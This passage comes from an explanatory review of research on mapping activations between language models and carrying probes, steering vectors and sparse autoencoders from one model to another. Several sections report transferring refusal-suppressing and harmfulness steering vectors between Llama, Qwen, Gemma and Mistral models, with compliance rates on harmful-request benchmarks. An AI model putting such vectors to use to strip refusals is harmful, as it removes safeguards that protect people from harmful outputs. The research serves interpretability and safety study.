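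Relative representations have two limitations. First, the receiving network must be trained to take lists of similarities as input, which an off-the-shelf language model isn't, so Moschella also studied translating directly from one space to the other. Second, the method assumes that angles match between the two spaces. They don't in the three-text example, where texts 2 and 3 are at right angles in the source (a cosine of 0) but point almost the same way in the target (0.98). Much of this mismatch comes from the offset, and subtracting the averages first brings the cosines to −0.80 in the source and −0.86 in the target. The rest comes from the uneven stretch, which an affine map could undo but relative representations can't.

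### Translation without any pairs

Every method described so far needs pairs of vectors, one from each model, for the same or corresponding inputs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did without such pairs for text embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarize a passage. Suppose someone has a database of embeddings from an unknown model, but has neither the texts nor the model. They can still embed other texts with their own model. If the two sets of points have the same uneven shape, there may be only one good way to align them, just as one can match two copies of a lopsided triangle without labels on the corners.

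Their method, vec2vec, gives each model one small network that translates its embeddings into a shared space and another that translates them back out. Training combines four goals:

- A second set of networks tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- An embedding taken into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- So should an embedding translated into the other model's space and back again.
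- The dot product of any two embeddings should stay the same after translation.

A translator trained only to fool the discriminator could produce a realistic embedding of the wrong text. The other three training goals make that harder.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on two non-overlapping sets of a million passages, both drawn from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They then translated the embeddings of new passages and checked whether each was nearest to the correct one out of 8,192. Their five main models formed 20 ordered pairs. Six of these were among the three models built on BERT, an early language model, whose embeddings were already so similar that copying the vectors unchanged found nearly every match. On the other 14 pairs, vec2vec got 82–100% right, while copying got essentially none right. A set of standard matching algorithms also got essentially none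 right, even though Jha and colleagues gave them the list of correct targets to choose from.

Average cosine similarity, which papers often report first, is a poor guide to whether translated embeddings can be matched to the right passages. For one pair of models, vec2vec's translations had an average cosine of 0.87 with the correct embeddings and matched 95% of passages, while the best of the matching algorithms had a cosine of 0.85 and matched none. Presumably the target model's embeddings all point in broadly similar directions, so even the wrong passage's embedding has a high cosine. On hospital records, which were unlike the training texts, the same translator still had a cosine of 0.85 but matched only 8%.

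The task was made easier by drawing both training sets from the same collection, so the two clouds could be expected to have the same shape. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Still, matching at these rates without any pairs would hardly be possible unless the models arranged texts in much the same way. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), attempts the same task using only linear maps.

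### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Jha and colleagues present their result as a strong form of a conjecture from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The conjecture is that as neural networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows because both come from the same world.

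Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect different networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency may strengthen with size and steer them away from peculiar ones.

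They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Imagine a network that learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, tend to occur close together in time. Under some conditions, its best strategy is to give them vectors f(a) and f(b) such that

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. The logarithm is their pointwise mutual information, which is high if the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Now suppose that every event in this world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that either is enough to identify the event. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same dot products, apart from the constant. And two sets of vectors with the same dot products, apart from a constant, can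 differ only by a rotation or reflection and a shift. In this idealized world, then, a Procrustes map would fit perfectly.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and text don't carry exactly the same information. Many different photographs can fit the same sentence, for example, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two inputs share limits how similar their representations can become. In a preliminary test, they shortened detailed captions of photographs and found that language models' representations of the shorter captions matched vision models' representations of the photographs less well.

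Huh and colleagues' main evidence uses a score called mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, it is the fraction of the k nearest neighbours in one model that are also among the k nearest in the other, and these fractions are averaged over all inputs. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of other tasks were more similar to each other than weaker ones were. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, and found that better language models matched the vision models more closely.

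The highest score in this second comparison was only 0.16 out of 1. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 pictures, that means 1.6 of the 10 neighbours were shared on average, well above the 0.1 or so expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or reflects major differences.

### Does the evidence for convergence hold up?

Much of the later debate concerns how to measure similarity. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the index that the stitching studies used, can be written with the matrices from the regression:

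CKA = ‖C‖² / (‖S‖ ‖T‖)

where T = Σ yyᵀ and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if the two sets of points differ only by a rotation or reflection, a shift and a change of overall scale. For the three-text example it is 0.91, although an affine map fits perfectly, because the map stretches one direction twice as much as the other. Nearest-neighbour scores ignore distances except to rank them.

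The choice of measure matters a lot. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues themselves found only a very weak trend when they used CKA. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a possible reason to distrust the trends more generally. Larger models can score higher just because they are larger, and picking the best match among many layers inflates scores further. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the inputs, so that the two models' activations no longer belonged to the same items, and recalculated the score to see what chance alone would produce.

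| Measure | What it compares | Trend with model size after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Similarity between every pair of inputs | Largely disappears |
| SVCCA | The most strongly correlated directions in the two spaces | Largely disappears |
| Procrustes distance | What remains after the best rotation | Largely disappears |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to each other | Remains |

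Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian view. It is considerably weaker than the original claim, because the idealized argument predicts that the distances should agree too, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using measures that compare both neighbours and distances. The trend with model size weakens as these measures require stricter agreement in distance.

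Even the neighbour scores depend on the size of the test set. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a castle may be the only other castle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison of vision and language models with up to a million pictures, where matching neighbours requires agreement on much finer details. The link between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models weakened as the set grew. This suggests the two kinds of model share broad categories more than fine distinctions.

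Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between untrained, randomly initialized ones. The paper argues that the transformer architecture itself produces considerable similarity and that training makes the models less alike. Given what Gröger and colleagues found about uncorrected CKA, the result may be due as much to the index as to the models. Either way, a raw CKA of 0.6 or 0.8 between two language models is not evidence that they learned the same things.

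*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between representations can't settle what the models represent, a philosophical objection that would apply even if the measurements were perfect. If two models respond in the same way to cats and to small foxes at dusk, they may both represent cats and misclassify the foxes, or both represent something broader that includes both animals. Models trained on similar data could therefore agree because they have learned the same spurious pattern, rather than because both represent the world accurately.

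Useful maps can still exist despite these criticisms, which mostly concern whether similarity between models grows with size and whether it reflects reality. A map only requires that two particular models be related in a simple enough way. Agreement on neighbours would not guarantee a good affine map either, because one space could be a bent version of the other, with the same neighbours but no affine relation. The most direct test is to fit a map between two models and try it on new texts.

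### Which layers to match

Fitting a map between two language models first requires choosing which layers to connect. The usual rule is to match layers at equal relative depth, so if the source has 36 layers and the target has 16, source layer 18 maps to target layer 8. Terminal alignment instead counts back from the output. Target layer 8 is eight layers from the end, so source layer 28 maps to it. A third option is to compute CKA or a correlation for every pair of layers and choose the pair with the highest score.

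*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) presents MATCHA, a network that learns which source layers to use for each target layer. It takes the source model's last-token activations from all layers at once and predicts the target's at all layers. As in attention, it compares queries with keys. Each target layer has a learned query vector, and each source layer's activation produces a key. The comparison gives each target layer a set of weights, one per source layer, that add up to 1. For example, target layer 8 might take 40% from source layer 17, 35% from layer 18 and the rest from their neighbours. One matrix, shared by all layers, then converts each blend to the target's width, and a small feed-forward network corrects the result. Because the keys depend on the activations, the weights can differ from prompt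 to prompt.

The experiment covered seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: three from the Llama family, three from Qwen2.5 and one from Gemma, which makes 42 ordered pairs. Each map was fitted on about 1,000 prompts and tested on 300 others. The table shows how often the mapped activation was closer to the target model's activation for the same prompt than to its activation for any other prompt.

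| Method | Equal depth | Deeper source | Shallower source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 83% | 85% | 81% |
| Relative depth | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| Terminal | 72% | 76% | – |
| Layers weighted by CKA | 54% | 63% | 57% |
| Command-V (relative depth, separate linear regressions) | 54% | 62% | 63% |
| Optimal transport | 3% | 4% | 4% |

When the search ran in the other direction, from the target's real activation to the nearest mapped one, MATCHA found the right match 96–97% of the time and relative depth 86–92%. MATCHA's advantage was largest between model families. These are good results for maps fitted on so few prompts, and they are much stronger evidence that maps exist than a similarity score would be. But the 300 prompts covered very different subjects, so a map could pick out the right prompt without preserving much detail. MATCHA scored 0.42–0.46 and relative depth 0.41–0.45 on the overlap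 between the five most likely next words, which is a measure closer to behaviour.

The learned weights mostly follow relative depth, but each target layer draws on a band of source layers, and accuracy fell when Sudakov and colleagues allowed only one. The evidence is weaker for their claim that the best match depends on the prompt. Versions of MATCHA trained with a fixed table of weights did worse than the full method. But when they replaced the trained model's changing weights with their average, the averaged version was best in 21 of the 42 pairs at searching from the target's real activation to the nearest mapped one, and the full method was best in 19. In the opposite direction, the full method was best in 25 pairs and the averaged version in 10. The averaged version failed badly in some pairs, especially with Gemma as the target.

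### Better maps, but not always better steering

Sudakov and colleagues then used the maps to apply tools built for one model to another. The first tool was a probe that predicts whether a model is about to answer a trivia question wrongly. They mapped the second model's activations into the space of the model the probe was built for and ran the probe there. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe rates a random wrongly answered question as more likely to be wrong than a random correctly answered one. Guessing gives 0.5. MATCHA scored 0.66–0.69, and relative depth 0.65–0.66. A linear version of MATCHA, without the feed-forward network, had the best score in 11 of the 42 pairs, compared with 9 for the full method. Its average score was 0.69 for pairs within a model family and 0.65 for pairs from different families. Probes evidently work almost as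 well across families as within them, but all the scores are modest.

The second tool was a steering vector that suppresses refusals. To apply Llama's vector to Qwen, for example, they mapped Qwen's activations into Llama's space, added the vector, and mapped the result back. They also did the round trip without the vector and added only the difference between the two results to Qwen's layers, so that mapping errors would largely cancel. They counted how often the steered model complied with harmful requests from three standard test sets.

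| Pairs | AdvBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Llama | 81% | 83% | 76% |
| Within Qwen | 26% | 45% | 40% |
| Between families | 39% | 52% | 45% |

These are averages of MATCHA's results for individual pairs. Steering worked better within families overall (54%, 64% and 58%), but only because of the Llama models. It worked less well between Qwen models than between models from different families.

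How often a map found the right prompt was also a surprisingly poor predictor of how well it steered. Sudakov and colleagues tried a plain neural network that takes in all the source's layers at once and has no layer map. It found the right prompt only 56% of the time on average, compared with 83% for MATCHA, but it steered about as well (45%, 57% and 49% on the three test sets, compared with 43%, 56% and 49% for MATCHA). Optimal transport almost never found the right prompt, yet it gave the highest compliance of any method in seven to nine pairs per test set.

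One possible reason is that refusal is easy to disrupt, so a crude map might produce a vector that disrupts it without preserving much of what the original vector represents. For each pair, Sudakov and colleagues tried a range of strengths in both directions and kept whichever produced the most compliance on a separate set of prompts. They compared the results with no steering and with each model's own vector, but a random vector tuned in the same way would have been a better test of this explanation.

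## How are steering vectors, probes and sparse autoencoders carried across?

To use one model's probe or steering vector on another, Sudakov and colleagues mapped activations between the two models for every prompt. Translating the tool itself once is usually simpler, because it can then be used on the target model without the source model or the map. Steering vectors and probes require different translation rules, even though both are directions. Translating a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires both rules.

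### Making and adding a steering vector

The most common steering vector is the difference of averages from the first section, a method known as contrastive activation addition:

v = (average of h over texts with the concept) − (average of h over texts without it)

Here h is the activation at a fixed layer, usually at the text's last token. The texts often come in pairs that differ only in the concept. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the question "Is 'What a nice day' happy?", followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. Subtracting one activation from the other mostly cancels what the two texts share, such as their topic and wording. A related method, representation engineering, uses pairs of instructions such as "Pretend you're happy" and "Pretend you're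 sad". It takes the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most, instead of their average.

While the model generates text, one changes its activations at the chosen layer to

h′ = h + α v / ‖v‖

and the later layers process h′ as usual. Some researchers do this at every token and others only from the end of the prompt onwards. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. If α is too small nothing much happens, and if it is too large the model produces nonsense. Huang and colleagues note that nobody has an automatic way to choose it, so researchers tune it by hand. Sadeghi and Becker also multiply the push by the length of h, which makes a given α comparable between models whose activations differ greatly in scale.

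### Two transfer rules

Suppose a forward map turns source activations into target activations, y = Wx + b, and a reverse map goes the other way, x = Ry + r. A steering vector v moves a source activation from x to x + v. Mapping both points and subtracting gives

(W(x + v) + b) − (Wx + b) = Wv

The offset cancels, so the matching steering vector in the target is Wv.

A probe w doesn't move anything. It takes an activation and returns the score w · x. The target model supplies y rather than x, so we substitute the reverse map:

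w · (Ry + r) = (Rᵀw) · y + w · r

where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped. The carried probe is Rᵀw. The leftover term w · r is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect which texts score highest, but one needs it to keep using the original threshold.

The three-text example from the previous section shows how steering vectors and probes are carried across differently. Its forward map sends (p, q) to (3 − 2q, 1 + p), so its reverse map sends (s, t) to (t − 1, 1.5 − 0.5s). As a steering vector, the direction (1, 1) adds 1 to both p and q, which changes the target's coordinates by (−2, 1). As a probe, the same direction computes p + q, which equals −0.5s + t + 0.5 in the target's coordinates, so the carried probe is (−0.5, 1) with a constant of 0.5.

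| Text | Source activation | Source score | Target activation | Score with (−0.5, 1), plus 0.5 | Score with (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (3, 1) | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | (3, 2) | 1 | −4 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The correctly carried probe reproduces every score. Carrying the probe as if it were a steering vector makes it score text 3 well above text 2, although the original probe scored them equally. Carrying the steering vector as if it were a probe gives (−0.5, 1). Adding this to a target activation corresponds to a push of (1, 0.25) in the source, which raises q only a quarter as much as p. The two rules differ because the map doubles lengths along one direction. The steering vector's component in that direction has to double as well, while the probe's has to halve to keep the scores the same. A rotation doesn't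 change any lengths, so the two rules then give the same vector.

With real models, the two maps are inexact and not perfect inverses of each other, so a carried probe only roughly reproduces the original scores. Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on their LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models, using maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts, and found that each kind of direction transferred well only under its own rule. Carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probe, and carried steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vector.

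### Two maps that undo each other

Both rules come from Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They joined a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and fitted the two maps together by minimizing

‖Wx + b − y‖² + ‖Ry + r − x‖² + ‖R(Wx + b) + r − x‖² + ‖W(Ry + r) + b − y‖²

The first two terms are the ordinary errors of the two maps. The last two penalize any change in an activation after it is mapped to the other model and back. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They chose the layer in the larger model whose activations correlated best with those of the chosen layer in the smaller one.

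They then used the maps to stitch the two models together and measured the next-token loss. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better.

| | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma-2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Larger model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Smaller into larger | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
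| Larger into smaller | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Smaller to larger and back | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Larger to smaller and back | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues consider the stitched models close to the intact ones and attribute the gap to the smaller model, which they say limits any hybrid's performance. That fits GPT-2, where the smaller-into-larger hybrid does almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small. It doesn't fit Gemma, where the same kind of hybrid does much worse than the 2B model alone and, by geometric mean, gives the correct token about 40% of the probability that the intact 9B model gives it. The map itself must therefore be losing something. The round trips look better, but the maps were trained directly to make them accurate, and an activation could return intact even if the other model couldn't use its mapped version.

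### Carrying a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has thousands of features, and each feature i has two directions. The first, eᵢ, detects the feature, and the second, dᵢ, rebuilds the activation from it:

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + cᵢ) and x ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + d₀

where σ sets weak responses to zero. In effect, eᵢ is a probe and dᵢ is a steering vector. To use the SAE on the target model, one could map the target's activation back to the source, run the SAE there, and map the result forward again. Chen and colleagues showed that these three steps collapse into a single new SAE for the target:

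- the detecting direction eᵢ becomes Rᵀeᵢ;
- the bias cᵢ becomes cᵢ + eᵢ · r, which takes in the constant left over from the probe rule;
- the rebuilding direction dᵢ becomes Wdᵢ;
- the base point d₀ becomes Wd₀ + b, with the offset this time, because it is a position and not a displacement.

No training is involved, but the resulting SAE is mediocre. In Gemma, the original SAE left 21% of the variance in the 2B model's activations unexplained, and the carried version left 42% unexplained in the 9B model. The figures for GPT-2 were 11% and 39%, and for Pythia 17% and 52%. This is partly because the carried directions can span no more dimensions than the smaller model has. In Gemma, they span at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions, and the SAE can't detect or rebuild anything in the rest.

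A transferred SAE is a good starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, an SAE that started from the transferred weights explained about 90% of the variance after 30–50% less computation than one that started from random weights. This includes the computation needed to fit the maps, which is only about 1% of a full SAE training run. The transferred SAE's features also rotated less during training, as one would expect if many of them started near their final positions.

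The method saves computation only if someone has already trained an SAE on the smaller model. Training that SAE takes more computation than the head start saves, so the method is worthwhile only for people who want SAEs for both models. It also isn't worthwhile for small dictionaries. Chen and colleagues fitted rough curves of error against computation, and the error fell more slowly when training started from the transferred SAE than from a random start (exponents of 0.14 versus 0.16 in Pythia, and 0.10 versus 0.15 in GPT-2). If those curves hold, the advantage shrinks as training gets longer.

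Probes transferred better than whole SAEs. On eight yes-or-no classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia 70M's activations and applied to mapped activations from Pythia 160M was about as accurate on average as one trained directly on Pythia 160M. Without retraining, probes that used only a few SAE features also beat probes that used randomly chosen features on most tasks. They did badly at recognizing programming and human languages, but retraining them on the same transferred features fixed this.

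### Steering Gemma into other languages

Chen and colleagues tried to steer the two Gemma models to answer English prompts in another language. They built each vector from Europarl, a collection of translated speeches from the European Parliament, by subtracting the average activation on English tokens from the average on the other language's tokens. They then set the activation's component along the vector to its typical value for text in that language, rather than adding a fixed amount of the vector. They measured this typical value again in the target model. To test the steering, they counted how many of 163 answers were in the right language.

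| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 63% | 9% | 62% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

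Without steering, at most 1% of answers were in the target language, so the successes came from steering. Results varied widely by language. German transferred almost perfectly in both directions and Czech hardly at all, though each model's own Czech vector worked about half the time. Transfer tended to work better for languages more common in OpenWebText. The maps were probably trained on too little Czech or Latvian text to map those languages' vectors accurately.

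French is the oddest case. The 9B model's own vector almost never works there, while the vector carried over from the 2B model does. Yet the 9B vector makes the 2B model answer in French 77% of the time, so it must contain a usable French direction. Perhaps the strength was wrong for the larger model, or the vector has some disruptive component that the map removes. Either way, a carried vector can steer a model better than the model's own vector. Chen and colleagues score each language by dividing the carried vector's success rate by the own vector's and capping the result at 1, so French counts as a perfect transfer.

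Steering towards other instructions, such as a required format, worked less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that the markers separating turns in a chat are the cause. They computed these steering vectors at the end of a formatted prompt, close to those markers, but fitted the maps on web text without them.

### Which features survive the transfer

Chen and colleagues also compared individual SAE features before and after transfer. For each token, they multiplied a feature's activation by how much its direction raises the score of the actual next word. They then checked whether this product was correlated between the two models.

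To separate structural features from semantic ones, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature for the last comma in a list responds to both sentences, so they classed it as structural. A feature for food responds only to the first, so it is semantic. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, which would leave the grammatical part of the space much the same. However, the sorting is noisy, and the measure is only a correlation.

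A few features with known functions kept them after transfer from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. In both models, two features write mostly to directions that barely affect the output of the final vocabulary matrix, a pattern typical of features that adjust the model's confidence. Another feature turns down an attention head in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium it also turned down a head, but it turned up a different one, which the researchers couldn't explain.

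### An argument for affine maps

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, worked on the same pair of Gemma models and tried to explain why affine maps should work at all. Their hypothesis is that an affine map exists between the activations of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They imagine a large set of features common to all such models. An input x activates some of these features, which add up to a vector z(x) in a shared space, and each model sees a flattened version of that space:

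source activation = P z(x) + constant, and target activation = Q z(x) + constant

If so, one can undo P to recover z(x) and then apply Q, which gives an affine map from source to target. But the shared space has more dimensions than either model, so P discards information, and undoing it can restore only the part that the source model kept. The argument also holds only if both models activate the same features equally strongly. It therefore explains why an approximate map should exist and gives a reason to expect losses like those Chen and colleagues measured.

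As evidence for shared features, Bello and colleagues took SAEs for the two Gemma models, each with 16,384 directions, and used linear regression to predict the smaller model's matrix of directions from the larger model's. The remaining error was about 114, much less than for random matrices, but close to what two unrelated SAEs would give. If every direction has length 1, as is usual, the smaller model's matrix has a total size of 128, and a regression with 3,584 predictors would reduce that to about 113 by chance alone. The random matrices may have left a larger error because their entries were larger. The regression also matches features by their position in each SAE, and there is no reason why feature 500 in one should correspond to feature 500 in the other.

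The steering experiments are more convincing. Bello and colleagues fitted the map on ten million tokens of general text for base models, and added conversations for chat models. They built a vector to counter refusal from 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts, transferred it between the models in both directions, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The transferred vector worked about as well as the target model's own vector, though they used only 15 answers at each steering strength. For most tasks in a larger set of multiple-choice questions about behaviour, the 2B model's vectors shifted the 9B model's answers much as the 9B model's own vectors did.

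Bello and colleagues' formula for the carried vector, Wv + b, includes the offset b, which contradicts the rule derived above. In the small example, it would turn the direction (1, 1) into (1, 2), which is the position of text 4, not a direction. Presumably the offset in Gemma was too small to matter. They also mention a concurrent study that found mixed or negative results for affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear map.

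### Fitting the map on the concept itself

Huang and colleagues went beyond a single model family, carrying vectors between the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used eleven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy, happiness and harmfulness. Their map is a least-squares matrix with no offset or penalty. In the main experiment, they fitted it on the same texts that define the concept.

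The carried vectors did about as well as the target's own, but this was close to guaranteed. As the previous section explained, an unpenalized map can exactly reproduce the target's activations when there are fewer texts than source coordinates. If it does so on the texts that define the concept, it also turns the source's difference of averages into the target's, so the transferred vector is the target's own. The results suggest that something like this happened. For survival instinct, for example, the probability Llama 2 gave the matching answer rose from 34% without steering to 60.00% with its own vector, 59.95% with Qwen2's and 59.97% with Llama 3.1's.

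A second experiment is therefore much more informative. Huang and colleagues fitted the map on texts about a different concept, then steered towards harmfulness. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Source and target | No steering | Target's own vector | Map fitted on harmfulness | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Llama 2 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 2 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 36% |
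| Llama 2 to Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 to Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 88% | 32% |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 | 4% | 100% | 96% | 38% |
| Qwen2 to Llama 3.1 | 4% | 100% | 98% | 64% |

The average falls from 94% to 51%. This is still a large effect and good evidence that maps generalize from one concept to another, but it is well short of the parity in the first experiment. On the other concepts, most of the transferred vectors still moved the target in the intended direction, though often by less.

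Huang and colleagues also carried a harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B to Qwen2 7B. When steered with this vector, the small model gave harmful answers at most 54% of the time, and the large model more than 85% of the time. They present this as a weak model's vector controlling a stronger one, but they again fitted the map on the concept's own texts, so much of the vector may have come from the stronger model.

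### Maps between vocabularies

One can also fit a map without running text through either model. A language model scores each token by taking the dot product of the last activation and that token's row in the model's final matrix. Two models with the same tokenizer have rows for the same tokens, so these rows can be paired to fit the map. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map on 100,000 such pairs and applied it to steering vectors from the middle layers, a method they named Emb2Emb.

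There are two reasons why a map between final matrices could also work halfway through a network. First, Lee and colleagues point out that adding a token's row to the last activation makes that token more likely. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a vector added earlier should still be partly present at the end. Second, steering vectors tend to lie near the rows of relevant words. In Llama 3, the tokens nearest to a vector for short-sighted choices included "simpler" and "shorter", and those nearest to its opposite included "wait". The same was true after transfer.

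Lee and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models for seven behaviours. In most cases, the probability of the matching answer changed with the steering strength much as it did with the 8B model's own vectors. Vectors against toxic language also transferred between four sizes of GPT-2, with similar reductions in most cases. The results are mostly curves and bar charts, so it's hard to give a single success rate. The method probably won't work equally well everywhere, because the relative positions of tokens matched closely across sizes in GPT-2 and in the final matrices of Llama 3, but much less in Gemma-2.

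*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* improves on this idea by accounting for the later layers. It measures how a small change at a middle layer affects the last layer, averages this over many texts into a matrix J, and replaces each word's row u with Jᵀu. Because a word's row is a scoring function, this is the probe rule applied between two layers of one model. The new vector is the direction at the middle layer that most raises the word's score, there or later in the text. The paper fits a rotation between models from different families, using the vectors of 6,000 words that are single tokens in all the models, and uses it to carry across the vectors of 300 other words. Because the map is a rotation, these vectors transform the same way whether they are treated as probes or as steering vectors.

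The test of a carried vector was whether its side effects on 2,499 other words resembled those of the target's own vector. Steering towards "dog", for example, should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", and by similar amounts with either vector. Halfway through the network, the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.78 for the rotation, 0.85 for the best linear map and 0.68 for a linear map fitted on the plain rows, as in Emb2Emb. At 20–33% of the network's depth, the plain rows gave only 0.44–0.48. The final matrix is therefore a reasonable guide to the middle of a network but a poor one to its early layers.

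The method also works between text and images. Vectors from four language models, rotated into a model that answers questions about pictures, could replace one object with another in its answers. In 92% of tests, adding a carried vector to one half of a picture made the model report the new object only in that half.

### Shared anchors

With any of these methods, each new pair of models needs a new map. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) avoid this with a version of the relative representations described in the previous section. They run 300 fixed prompts, the anchors, through every model. For each model, they subtract the average anchor activation and scale each result to length 1, which gives a matrix A with one row per anchor. A direction v of length 1 in any model becomes a list of 300 cosines, Av. They average the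 lists from several source models into one list c. In a new model with anchor matrix B, the steering vector is Bᵀc, the sum of B's rows weighted by the entries of c.

The new model needs only the 300 anchors and no examples of the behaviour. However, Bᵀc is not a true inverse. Even if it were used to rebuild a direction in the original model, it would make the components along which the anchors vary most too large and lose any component outside the anchors' span.

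Kim and Han used five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families, and ten behaviours or topics, such as refusal, sentiment, toxicity and mathematics. Across the first four families, the anchor coordinates for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Kim and Han then trained classifiers on the anchor coordinates of all models but one and tested them on the remaining model. For those four families, the classifiers identified which of the ten categories a prompt belonged to 83% of the time. For distinguishing positive from negative examples of one behaviour, the average AUC was 0.95.

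Some of these tasks were easy. The toxicity test, for example, compares toxic comments with news stories, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing news. Where both sets of examples came from the same source, the AUC was 0.77 for anger against joy and 0.88 for positive against negative sentiment. The method needs very little data. With Mistral as the new model, 75 anchors worked almost as well as 300, and two source models worked almost as well as four.

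Kim and Han steered Mistral with the rebuilt vectors and compared the results with those from Mistral's own vectors and a random vector. The table shows how much each measure changed between steering strongly away from the behaviour and steering equally strongly towards it.

| Measure | Rebuilt vector | Mistral's own vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, prompts like those behind the vector | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
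| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

The rebuilt vectors clearly have more effect than random ones. They are nearly as effective as Mistral's own vectors for refusal, and a bit less than half as effective for sentiment and emotion. The refusal score is the share of answers that a safety classifier labels safe, so it includes harmless answers that aren't refusals. Steering towards bias gave erratic results even with Mistral's own vectors, and strong steering in any direction, including a random one, ruined Mistral's arithmetic.

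Gemma was the exception throughout. Its lists had an average cosine of 0.19 with those of the other families, and the ten-way classifier was right 16% of the time, not far above chance. Gemma probably does have the concepts, since Sadeghi and Becker's affine maps carried probes into and out of a later Gemma model and kept at least 81% of their above-chance performance. The poor match more likely comes from an uneven stretch between the spaces, which affine maps can correct but anchor coordinates can't.

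## When does a transferred direction work, and when does it only seem to?

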